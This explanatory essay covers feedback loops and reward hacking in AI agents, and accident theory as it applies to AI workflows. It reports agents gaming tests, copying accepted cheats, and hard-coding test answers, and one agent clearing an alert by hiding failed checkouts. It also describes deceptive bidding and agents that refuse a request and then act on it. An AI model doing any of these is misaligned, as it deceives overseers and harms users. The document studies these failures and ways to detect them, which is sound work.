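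Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if ε is smaller than γ/β. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the distance to that model after t rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the original distance. So εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the condition keeps it below 1. Above the threshold, retraining can fail to settle but doesn't always.

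Suppose the web shop forecasts weekly sales of a kettle and displays the kettle more prominently when the forecast is higher. The shop would sell 100 kettles a week from an ordinary position, and the display adds ε sales for every kettle forecast. Each week the shop retrains by setting the forecast to last week's sales. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, so the forecast settles if ε is below 1.

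| Times retrained | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Forecast, ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 210 |
| 2 | 175 | 331 |
| 3 | 188 | 464 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,853 |

At ε = 0.5 the forecast becomes almost perfectly accurate. It is still a poor guide to how much customers want the kettle, because half the sales come from the display. At ε = 1.1 the forecast keeps growing until the shop runs out of customers or stock.

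Retraining can also make a model's predictions alternate forever. If a navigation app predicts a jam on a shortcut, drivers avoid the shortcut and it stays clear. After retraining on that data, the app predicts a clear road the next day, and drivers fill it. In Perdomo and colleagues' version, the retrained prediction jumps between 0 and 1, while a constant prediction of one half would have the lowest error.

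Even a stable model may not be the most accurate one. Consider a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A forecast more extreme than the stable one has a lower error because it makes the coin easier to predict. A model can therefore gain accuracy by making people more predictable, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish this from better forecasting.

The researchers also simulated loan applicants who adjust some of their details to suit the bank's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. The applicants' data were real, but the researchers chose the rule for how applicants reacted. The theorem doesn't cover language models, because the loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex. For language models, the condition is mainly a reason to measure how much changes in the model change the data.

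### Gaming a measure without retraining

An agent can distort the metric it is trying to improve within a single run. Suppose one checkout page in ten waits 31 seconds for the database and the rest load in one second, so the average load time is four seconds. The on-call agent responds to the alert by setting the servers to stop waiting for the database after two seconds. The slow pages now end in an error message, and a tenth of the customers can't pay. If the average counts only pages that finish loading, it drops to one second and the alert clears.

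Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to reward. In-context reward hacking happens while a model revises its work in response to feedback, with no change to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that feedback loops could cause this, focusing on harmful side effects. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a narrower case, in which the same model wrote essays under one prompt and scored them under another. Its scores diverged from those of people using the same criteria.

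Later models have the problem too. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 184 programming problems to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the tests for each problem had swapped answers, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the researchers showed the model one failed test and scored its program on a separate set of correct tests. Both models did worse after revising than on their first attempt. Claude's scores kept falling from turn to turn, although they kept rising when the feedback came from correct tests.

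Most of the models tested seldom hard-coded the wrong answers. More often, they reinterpreted the problem so that the wrong answers looked right, which is harder to spot in the code. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, since a failed test usually does mean the program is wrong, but the experiment shows at least that these models trust feedback too much. Training a small model with some wrong tests included cut such revisions from 855 to 85, but the model then did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, perhaps because it had become slower to accept correct feedback.

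Correct tests can also mislead if they cover too little. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap. The worst gaps tended to grow with the size of the program.

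The gap is better read as a measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, though the researchers count all of it as reward hacking. One agent plainly cheated by building a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs, but features that work alone and fail together may just be bugs.

A feedback loop can also fail because of a flaw in the software that calculates the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model rewrote the instructions of another, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever version of the instructions produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept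 that version.

In another case, the optimising model filled a contract-checking agent's instructions with phrases that the judge scored highly. The agent's score for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but its precision at finding defects did not improve. These are one engineer's reports from systems in use, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

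When agents share a record of their work, each agent's output helps guide the others. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, and preregistered the design and analysis of each experiment.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade code written for particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program that failed the test or reporting the test as faulty, or it could cheat by writing code to make the faulty test pass. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments.

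| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence stating that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

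The contrast between 94 and 4 percent probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because those cheats came from live teammates, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead the next to do the same. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent in the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

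Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

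The evidence on whether cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. When agents moved to a second problem within the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 against 32 percent. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are of little use for estimating how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

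### Imitation and selection

The weights of Vaid's agents never changed, and nobody replaced the agents that scored badly, so cheating spread through what the agents read. An "accepted" label in the record could suggest to them that cheating is allowed, which would explain why changing only the label made such a difference. The recorded code also shows how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, which may be why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

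A reward can favor some agents over others even when the agents don't imitate one another. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 20 agents multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. They had no memory, did not see one another's work, and never learned how the market paid them or whether their answers were right. Each started with 1,000 currency units and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents.

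One market charged agents one unit per token and nothing for mistakes. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer, the starting average, lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth. Over 25 rounds, average use fell to 160 tokens and accuracy from 37 to 10 percent. Both fell through selection, without any agent deciding to put in less effort. Agents whose instructions led to short answers survived, and short answers to such problems are usually wrong.

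Both processes can occur in one workflow. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents copied cheats from teammates' code, and that a coordinating agent could send more work to cheating agents without cheating itself. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in these tests, whereas in Vaid's tests the OpenAI models copied them and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The model versions and the cheats differed between the studies, so neither result is a good basis for ranking the companies' models in general.

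An agent can also change itself in response to a reward. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues let agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after seeing the result. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent, and its bids became more deceptive. This is weak evidence that competition creates deception, because agents had deceived the client in at least 84 percent of single-round bids before any rewriting. Each agent also rewrote its instructions only once.

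Imitation and selection need different remedies. In Vaid's teams, when the record had not labelled the cheat, an honest agent's warning in the team chat held cheating to 20 percent, but when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated despite the warning. A warning should therefore reach the team before the cheat is accepted. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a warning would not change which agents went bankrupt. The operator would have to charge for wrong answers, and in a second market that did so, accuracy rose to 94 percent. If the web shop tried several on-call agents and kept the one with the fastest average page load, selection could likewise favour the one that cuts off slow customers, even if the agents never saw each other's settings.

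### Safety drift and operational hallucination

Operators may also judge an agent by what it writes, but its actions may not match. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes two such failures. In safety drift, an agent gradually abandons a safety limit it has stated, as when it refuses a harmful request and then carries it out step by step. In operational hallucination, an agent repeats actions that fit its own reasoning but not the state of the task, such as recalculating an average it has already found.

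The study is a small pilot covering four tasks and seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with at most ten turns per run. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". When the agents went straight to work, six of the seven models refused in words, but four of those six also used tools. In one logged run, the agent refused, read the patient file several times and then tried to run code that would delete the record.

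The scoring rule counted any tool call as a violation, even reading a file, so the results do not show that four models tried to delete the record. The refusal score combined the agent's plan with its final answer, so an agent that looked at the file and then refused would also count as a mismatch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure does not directly capture drift over time.

The researchers counted a run as stuck if the agent made the same tool call three times in a row. One of the seven models got stuck on the harmless task of averaging profits, and four got stuck on at least one of two ethical dilemmas. The researchers blame the design of the agent loop, which lacks an independent check on actions and progress. But all seven models ran in the same loop, and three showed neither failure when they went straight to work, so the choice of model evidently matters too.

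Yu and colleagues propose a supervisor program that compares each tool call with the agent's earlier refusals and stops repetition. In a replay of the recorded runs, it flagged every case of safety drift before the agent changed anything. The supervisor reused the logic that had scored those runs, which makes the result less impressive. The study usefully describes what to look for in a log, but it can't show how common either failure is.

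### Telling improvement from a drifting measure

Scores can rise while the work gets worse. Suppose a checker accepts 60 percent of answers and a tenth of those are wrong, so 54 percent of all answers are both accepted and correct. If acceptance rises to 80 percent but 40 percent of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 48 percent of all answers are both accepted and correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that when models were trained against an imperfect checker and half the accepted answers were wrong at the start, acceptance rose while correctness fell. The same training record was consistent with different trends in correctness, so more data from the same checker would not have shown which one was occurring.

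A held-out check uses cases withheld from the loop. In his largest set, Wahi gave the loop 81 cases and held out 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the loop's cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, which is fairly good evidence of real improvement. His other held-out groups had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the result by 12 to 25 points. The loop received only the overall held-out score, since details of the failures would have let it adapt to those cases too.

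Wahi also deliberately includes a case that an agent can pass only by cheating. He got the idea when agents scored 100 percent on a set that contained such a case by accident. The agents had found the stored answers, and without access to them the pass rate was 68 percent.

The judge should also be separate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared scores from the grader used in training with scores from an independent panel of models. With a weak grader, the training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not remove it.

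Held-out records are also limited because they predate the new system. In *Weight Coding* (2026), AI agents edited a recommendation model directly, and their gains on a standard accuracy measure shrank by an average of 4.5 points on held-out days but remained positive. This eases concern about overfitting, but old records can't show how people would react to the new recommendations. To measure those reactions, the operator needs a comparison group of people who aren't exposed to the new system while it runs.

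In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market that punished wrong answers and by 29 points in a neutral group, where the software removed and copied agents at random. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions, without any selection, may account for about half of the improvement.

Data from an untouched group can also steady the loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the training data does not react to the model, the limit on the gain falls to (1 − α)·εβ/γ. Suppose the shop leaves the kettle in its ordinary position for a fifth of its customers and includes their purchases in the training data. The gain drops from 1.1 to 0.88 and the forecast settles, but at 833, still far above the 100 kettles that would sell without the display. Scaling up the untouched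 customers' purchases to the whole shop would give the figure of 100 directly.

For the on-call agent, the shop could keep a random tenth of customers on the old timeout and compare the two groups' completed purchases instead of loading times. But all the customers share one database, so if the new timeout frees it up, pages also get faster for customers on the old timeout, and the test understates the benefit. The shop could avoid this by switching all customers between the two timeouts at random times, provided each period is long enough for the effects of the last one to fade.

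## What accident theory explains about software and where it fails

The shop's shared database lets one group of customers affect another in ways nobody planned. Charles Perrow based normal accident theory on connections of this kind. He was thinking mainly of power stations, chemical plants and ships. Some of his reasoning depends on facts about equipment that don't hold for programs, so parts of the theory may not apply to AI-enabled workflows.

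### Perrow's argument

Perrow assumes in *Accidents, Normal* that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure spreads before they can work out what is happening. Perrow concludes that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have an accident, however hard people try to prevent it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though he expects them to be rare.

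At Three Mile Island, three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any of them separately. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. According to Perrow, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was wrong, and the whole core could have melted otherwise.

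Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should control a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move quickly and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, but complexity calls for local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of small failures that interact in odd ways. He doubts that an organisation can do both, and sees no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. *Can software learn from nuclear power?* describes the same dilemma in online services. Control is often centralised, and complex failures then go unnoticed or misdiagnosed for hours.

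The theory covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow attributes most accidents to the failure of a component and considers those preventable. He also excludes the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters, which he blames on large, avoidable mistakes.

### The high-reliability reply

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers took the opposite approach and studied organisations that ran hazardous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their findings. These organisations study near misses closely, distrust simple explanations, keep a few people constantly aware of the whole operation, practise improvising, and let anyone raise an alarm and halt work. The researchers answer Perrow's dilemma by arguing that shared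 training and goals from the centre allow people to act locally, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the organisations in these studies were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that staff had "nearly full knowledge" of the technology, which is the opposite of interactive complexity. These safety records therefore seem to support Perrow, because he would expect such systems to be safe.

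The researchers' choice of cases is also a problem. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that studying only organisations with good records can't show that their habits caused those records, because organisations with poor records might have the same habits.

The sailor's power to abort a landing is still a useful model for workflows, but Leveson and colleagues explain that it works because the sailor can change the situation in only one direction, towards a state that is almost always safe. At a busy airport, though, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The web shop could let any step pause the on-call agent, but a pause at four in the morning, when the agent has cut the shop to three servers, would leave nothing to add servers before the evening rush.

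*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory. On their account, a reliable organisation slowly drifts away from its written procedures because shortcuts save effort and nothing goes wrong. The drift does little harm until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, and by then they are out of practice. High-reliability theory describes the organisation before it has drifted far, and Perrow's theory describes what can happen afterwards. An engineer who has let the on-call agent handle fifty alerts may be similarly out of practice when the agent stops working.

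### Is redundancy the only remedy?

Dulac and colleagues also object that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. They agree with him that redundancy adds complexity. For example, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling or limit the damage. A shipbuilder, for instance, can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

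The objection is partly unfair, because Perrow recommends in *Accidents, Normal* that some dangerous systems be redesigned to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and that others be abandoned or sharply reduced. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people will pay for safer designs. Perrow expects them to put efficiency ahead of safety, while Dulac and colleagues treat the balance between the two as something society can choose.

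Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow gives a whole industry one place on his chart, although engineers can build reactors or aircraft with very different amounts of coupling. An accident may therefore be inevitable in a particular design without being inevitable in the technology. This distinction matters even more for software, because redesigning it can be much cheaper than rebuilding a power station. The web shop, for example, could remove one connection by moving the agent's log searches to a separate database.

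### Applying Perrow to AI in 2023

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, applied Perrow's framework to AI. They judged the AI systems of the time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled. They expected the coupling to tighten and concluded that a normal accident would eventually happen.

They also added two properties to Perrow's pair. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so accidents can start in many places around the world. Incompleteness means that a model works only up to a certain accuracy and may do badly on inputs unlike its training data. Both additions still seem right, and incompleteness is especially useful because Perrow's theory doesn't account for parts that regularly make errors in normal operation.

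Several of the conditions Bianchi and colleagues assumed have changed. They wrote that few systems "pipe models together", though they mentioned language applications that did. By 2026, Hou and colleagues could scan thousands of public projects that used language-model agents. Bianchi and colleagues also described AI systems as highly specialised and unable to start tasks they were not designed for. Coding agents now choose most of their own actions, and in Anthropic's near miss, one came close to shutting down training jobs.

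Older translation software had separate stages with checks between them, and Bianchi and colleagues worried that using a single large model had removed those checks. AI-enabled workflows have brought back separate stages, and a person or program can inspect the text passed between them.

Their case for complexity is weaker. They cite the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, an early large language model, but Perrow uses the term for unplanned interactions between parts. A huge model that only labels photographs may have few of these. It is still hard to understand, but that is only one of the eight marks of complexity on Perrow's list. They also say Chernobyl confirms Perrow's theory, although Perrow does not count it as a system accident.

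One proposed way to loosen the coupling is a screen that asks the user to confirm an action. This would work if people read the screen, but Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, so a confirmation step may loosen the coupling much less than it appears to in a diagram.

### Harm without a failed part

Perrow is right to look at interactions, but he defines an accident as a kind of failure, and software can cause a loss while doing what its designers specified. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, its landing legs produced spurious sensor signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as touchdown and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed, although the legs, engines and software had all worked as specified.

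*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a similar accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after the catalyst had been added to the reactor, when it had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. A backup computer with the same instructions would also have kept the flow low.

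Leveson's alternative theory, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when nothing adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system safe, such as the rule that cooling must keep up with the reaction. The cause can be a broken part, but it can also be conflicting commands or a controller with a wrong model of the process. The on-call agent whose restarts slow the checkout page fits this description well, because no part of the shop is broken and the missing safeguard is a constraint that makes the agent wait for its last change to take effect.

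With STAMP, analysts also don't have to decide whether a language model's output counts as a failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a model's benchmark score is a property of one component, so even an excellent score doesn't establish that a system containing the model is safe.

STAMP has a weakness too. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some constraint that nothing enforced, so a good explanation in hindsight is weak evidence for the theory. A better test is whether people who use STAMP find hazards beforehand that others miss.

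Some accidents fall outside both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability school because their causes lie in software development. *Machine Failing*, a study of military software, describes a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. The cause was known and avoidable, and the study attributes the failure to the distance between the developers and the crews. A similar distance can separate the company that trains a model from the one that puts it in a workflow.

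### Backups that share their faults

Perrow's doubts about redundancy apply more strongly to software than to machines. A second pump protects a plant if the first wears out, because two pumps seldom wear out at the same time. It protects less against a problem that affects both pumps. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off the new oil plugs in each. A copy of a program has every fault of the original, so an identical backup does not protect against programming errors.

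One response is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote settles any disagreement. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions. According to the engineer and blogger Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests, and a surprising number failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen. Supporters of multiversion programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of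 the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only this one aspect of the method.

Voting among versions of a program may still catch many errors, but multiplying the versions' failure rates isn't a reliable way to calculate how many will get through, because it assumes that the versions fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA go further, arguing that experiments can't justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

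The comparison software can also cause problems. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the program that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Language models have revived N-version programming by making extra versions of a program easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. They have also made it common to have one model check another. Both practices work best if models make different mistakes, and recent measurements of whether they do are discouraging.

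*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts from three companies' models: GPT-4o and members of the Claude and Gemini families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data left the figure almost unchanged, at 0.78. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

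Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ between each pair and no tendency to guess too high or too low. The typical error of their average is then √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) times that of a single forecaster.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error, average of 3 | Typical error, average of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% of one forecaster's | 26% |
| 0.2 (typical of people) | 68% | 50% |
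| 0.77 (the three models) | 92% | 89% |

At a correlation of 0.77, consulting three models reduces the error by about 8 percent, and consulting fifteen barely improves on that.

The evidence on whether using a different supplier helps is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs did so more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both accurate overall. If that last pattern continues, better models will be worse at catching one another's mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. It tested small models on rough numerical estimates, and their average errors on the same questions correlated at about 0.65 on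 measures that limit the influence of outliers. In three of four comparisons, combining 14 or 15 models hardly reduced their shared bias.

Suppose the web shop's on-call agent misdiagnoses 10 percent of alerts and the reviewer is also wrong on 10 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 percent of alerts, but if the reviewer is wrong in 60 percent of the cases that mislead the agent, both are wrong on 6 percent. Choosing a reviewer from another company might lower that figure, but the shop would have to measure it. Anyone following Dietterich's advice to build AI systems from ensembles of diverse models would also have to measure the overlap, because models with different names may still make the same errors.

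### Connections through text and shared state

Perrow lists physical closeness among the marks of a complex system because a leak or a fire affects whatever is next to it. He objects to storing spent fuel on top of a reactor for this reason. In software, however, programs on machines in different countries can affect each other as easily as programs on the same machine. His more general idea of a common-mode connection, in which several parts depend on the same thing, still applies directly.

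Two parts of a system can interact through a single shared letter, even if they have no physical connection. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart identified it as R, so the pilot typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for why the pilot entered R, from haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

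Text can connect steps in an AI-enabled workflow in the same way. For example, the on-call agent's note from March influences a decision in June. An analyst should therefore group the parts of a workflow by what they can read and write, regardless of where they run.

Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, shows how to measure some of the complexity that accident theory describes. He drew a system's requirements as a graph, with an arrow wherever one variable depends on another. The number of independent paths through the graph shows how interconnected the system is. The arrows leaving a variable show how many others depend on it, and the arrows entering it show how many control it. He then had 32 people operate simulated versions of a lighting system. They found the more complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to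 use, and 5 of his 15 measures correlated with their judgments.

Such a graph could help the web shop find its most widely shared records, but it contains only the dependencies that someone wrote down. It also doesn't distinguish correcting loops from amplifying ones, because every added arrow raises the number of independent paths by one, whichever kind of loop it completes.

### Queues and rollback

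Slack loosens coupling in software as it does in a post office. If a program puts its requests in a queue instead of waiting for an immediate answer, the receiving service can stop for a minute without stopping the sender. Queuing also makes the response slower, according to the engineer's essay on Perrow.

But a queue can also keep a failure going, as the longer one did in Isaacs and colleagues' model. That queue would count as extra slack on Perrow's chart, but it filled with requests whose clients had already timed out. Slack therefore loosens coupling only while the queued work is still useful.

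Engineers can often restore a program to an earlier state, which gives software another form of slack that most machines don't have. Rollback lets a workflow retract a mistaken decision, as Perrow's university can, but only within its own records. Bianchi and colleagues mention a translation system that rendered "Good morning" as "Attack them", after which police arrested the man who had written the greeting. Correcting the translation would not undo his arrest. Similarly, the shop can restore an old timeout, but it can't recover the orders of customers who gave up and bought elsewhere.

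A workflow can therefore be loosely coupled at most steps but tightly coupled at the few that send money, messages or commands outside it. Giving the whole workflow a single position on Perrow's chart hides that difference, so an analyst should place each of those few steps separately.

### A failure that needs no second fault

In Perrow's account, a normal accident requires at least two failures that happen to interact. He counts feedback loops among the things that make surprising interactions more likely, but he doesn't rely on them to explain why an accident continues. A metastable failure needs only one trigger, because the sustaining effect then keeps the failure going.

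The AWS outage of October 2025 showed both patterns. It began much as Perrow would expect, with an unlucky overlap between two programs. The server-leasing system later collapsed, and the collapse continued without any further fault.

An engineer who follows Perrow's account might underestimate the risk of a long outage by multiplying the probabilities of several independent failures. Once a service is in a vulnerable state, however, the probability of a long outage is close to the probability of a single large enough shock. If such a shock happens once a year, a long outage will also happen about once a year.

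### Barriers that read the same context

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguishes active failures, which have an immediate effect, from latent failures, which can lie dormant for years. A poor management decision or a badly designed procedure is latent until something sets it off. As evidence, he cites an analysis of 387 root causes of events at nuclear power plants. People were responsible for at least 92 percent of these causes, but plant operators initiated only about 8 percent.

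Reason describes a system's defences as layers, and an accident as a "trajectory of opportunity" that passes through all of them. This became known as the Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice and an accident happens when the holes line up. The model makes adding defences look very effective, because if three defences each miss one error in ten independently, only one error in a thousand gets through.

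Kroll and colleagues criticise the model for assuming that failures are random. The assumption is especially doubtful when the barriers are language models reading the same text. Suppose the on-call agent records a wrong diagnosis, and the reviewer and a third model that decides whether to page the engineer both read it. If the diagnosis convinces all three, they amount to a single barrier. The reviewers in Xie and colleagues' teams did not stop the planted notice from spreading. An agent may also fabricate a report of its work, which would mislead every barrier that relies on it.

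Reason's original argument is sounder than the picture, because it traces many of the holes to decisions made higher up and so does not need to assume that the holes are independent. He also distinguishes types of failure from tokens. Poor training is a type, and the many different mistakes it leads to are its tokens. He advises organisations to correct the type, because the tokens are too varied to predict. In the web shop, the type is giving the reviewer only what the agent has written, and one wrong diagnosis is a token. Giving the reviewer the raw metrics would begin to correct the type, but adding another model with the same limited input would not.

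Dulac and colleagues are sceptical of barriers in general because each new one adds another way to fail. Their scepticism goes too far if it means that barriers are useless. A spending cap in the harness takes no input from the context, so a false sentence there can't change the limit.

### Is "inevitable" a testable claim?

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that Perrow's theory does not appear to be falsifiable. A long record without an accident can't refute it, because an accident may still happen. How an analyst classifies a particular accident also depends on where they draw the system's boundary. An accident-free record can't refute Bianchi and colleagues' claim that an AI accident is "only a matter of time" either, since they gave no rate or date.

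In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have placed some industries on his chart partly by their accident records. If he did, the chart can't explain those records. Leveson and colleagues add that it fits them badly anyway. The chart puts nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft in its dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners have a remarkably low accident rate. Mining is in a safer position on the chart but has historically been very dangerous. This comparison is rough, because the industries involve different hazards and Perrow expected normal accidents to be only a small share of all accidents.

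Perrow made one forecast that could be proved wrong. Many old programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared widespread breakdowns on 1 January 2000. In 1999, Perrow wrote that this "could be the quintessential Normal Accident" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). Many small failures followed, but they stayed isolated. Perrow gave much of the credit to earlier repairs, but also conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

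A narrower version of the theory can be tested. Among systems with similar hazards, the more complex and tightly coupled ones should have more accidents. Sammarco reports that Wolf's study of oil refineries found this pattern for fires, explosions and releases of hazardous material. This is the best direct evidence for Perrow here, but it is not conclusive. Wolf's complexity index was based partly on the number of units and connections in a refinery, so it would probably be higher for large plants, which also have more equipment that can leak. A fair test for AI-enabled workflows would compare ones that do the same job, score their loops and slack in advance, and count accidents per run.

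Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, has a good answer to the charge that Perrow's claim is empty. He explains that a billion-to-one coincidence becomes likely in a system with billions of opportunities for it. If each run of a workflow has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster this way, a service with a million runs a day has an even chance of disaster within about 690 days. No test of practical length would reveal the danger, and after a disaster each contributing event would look trivial.

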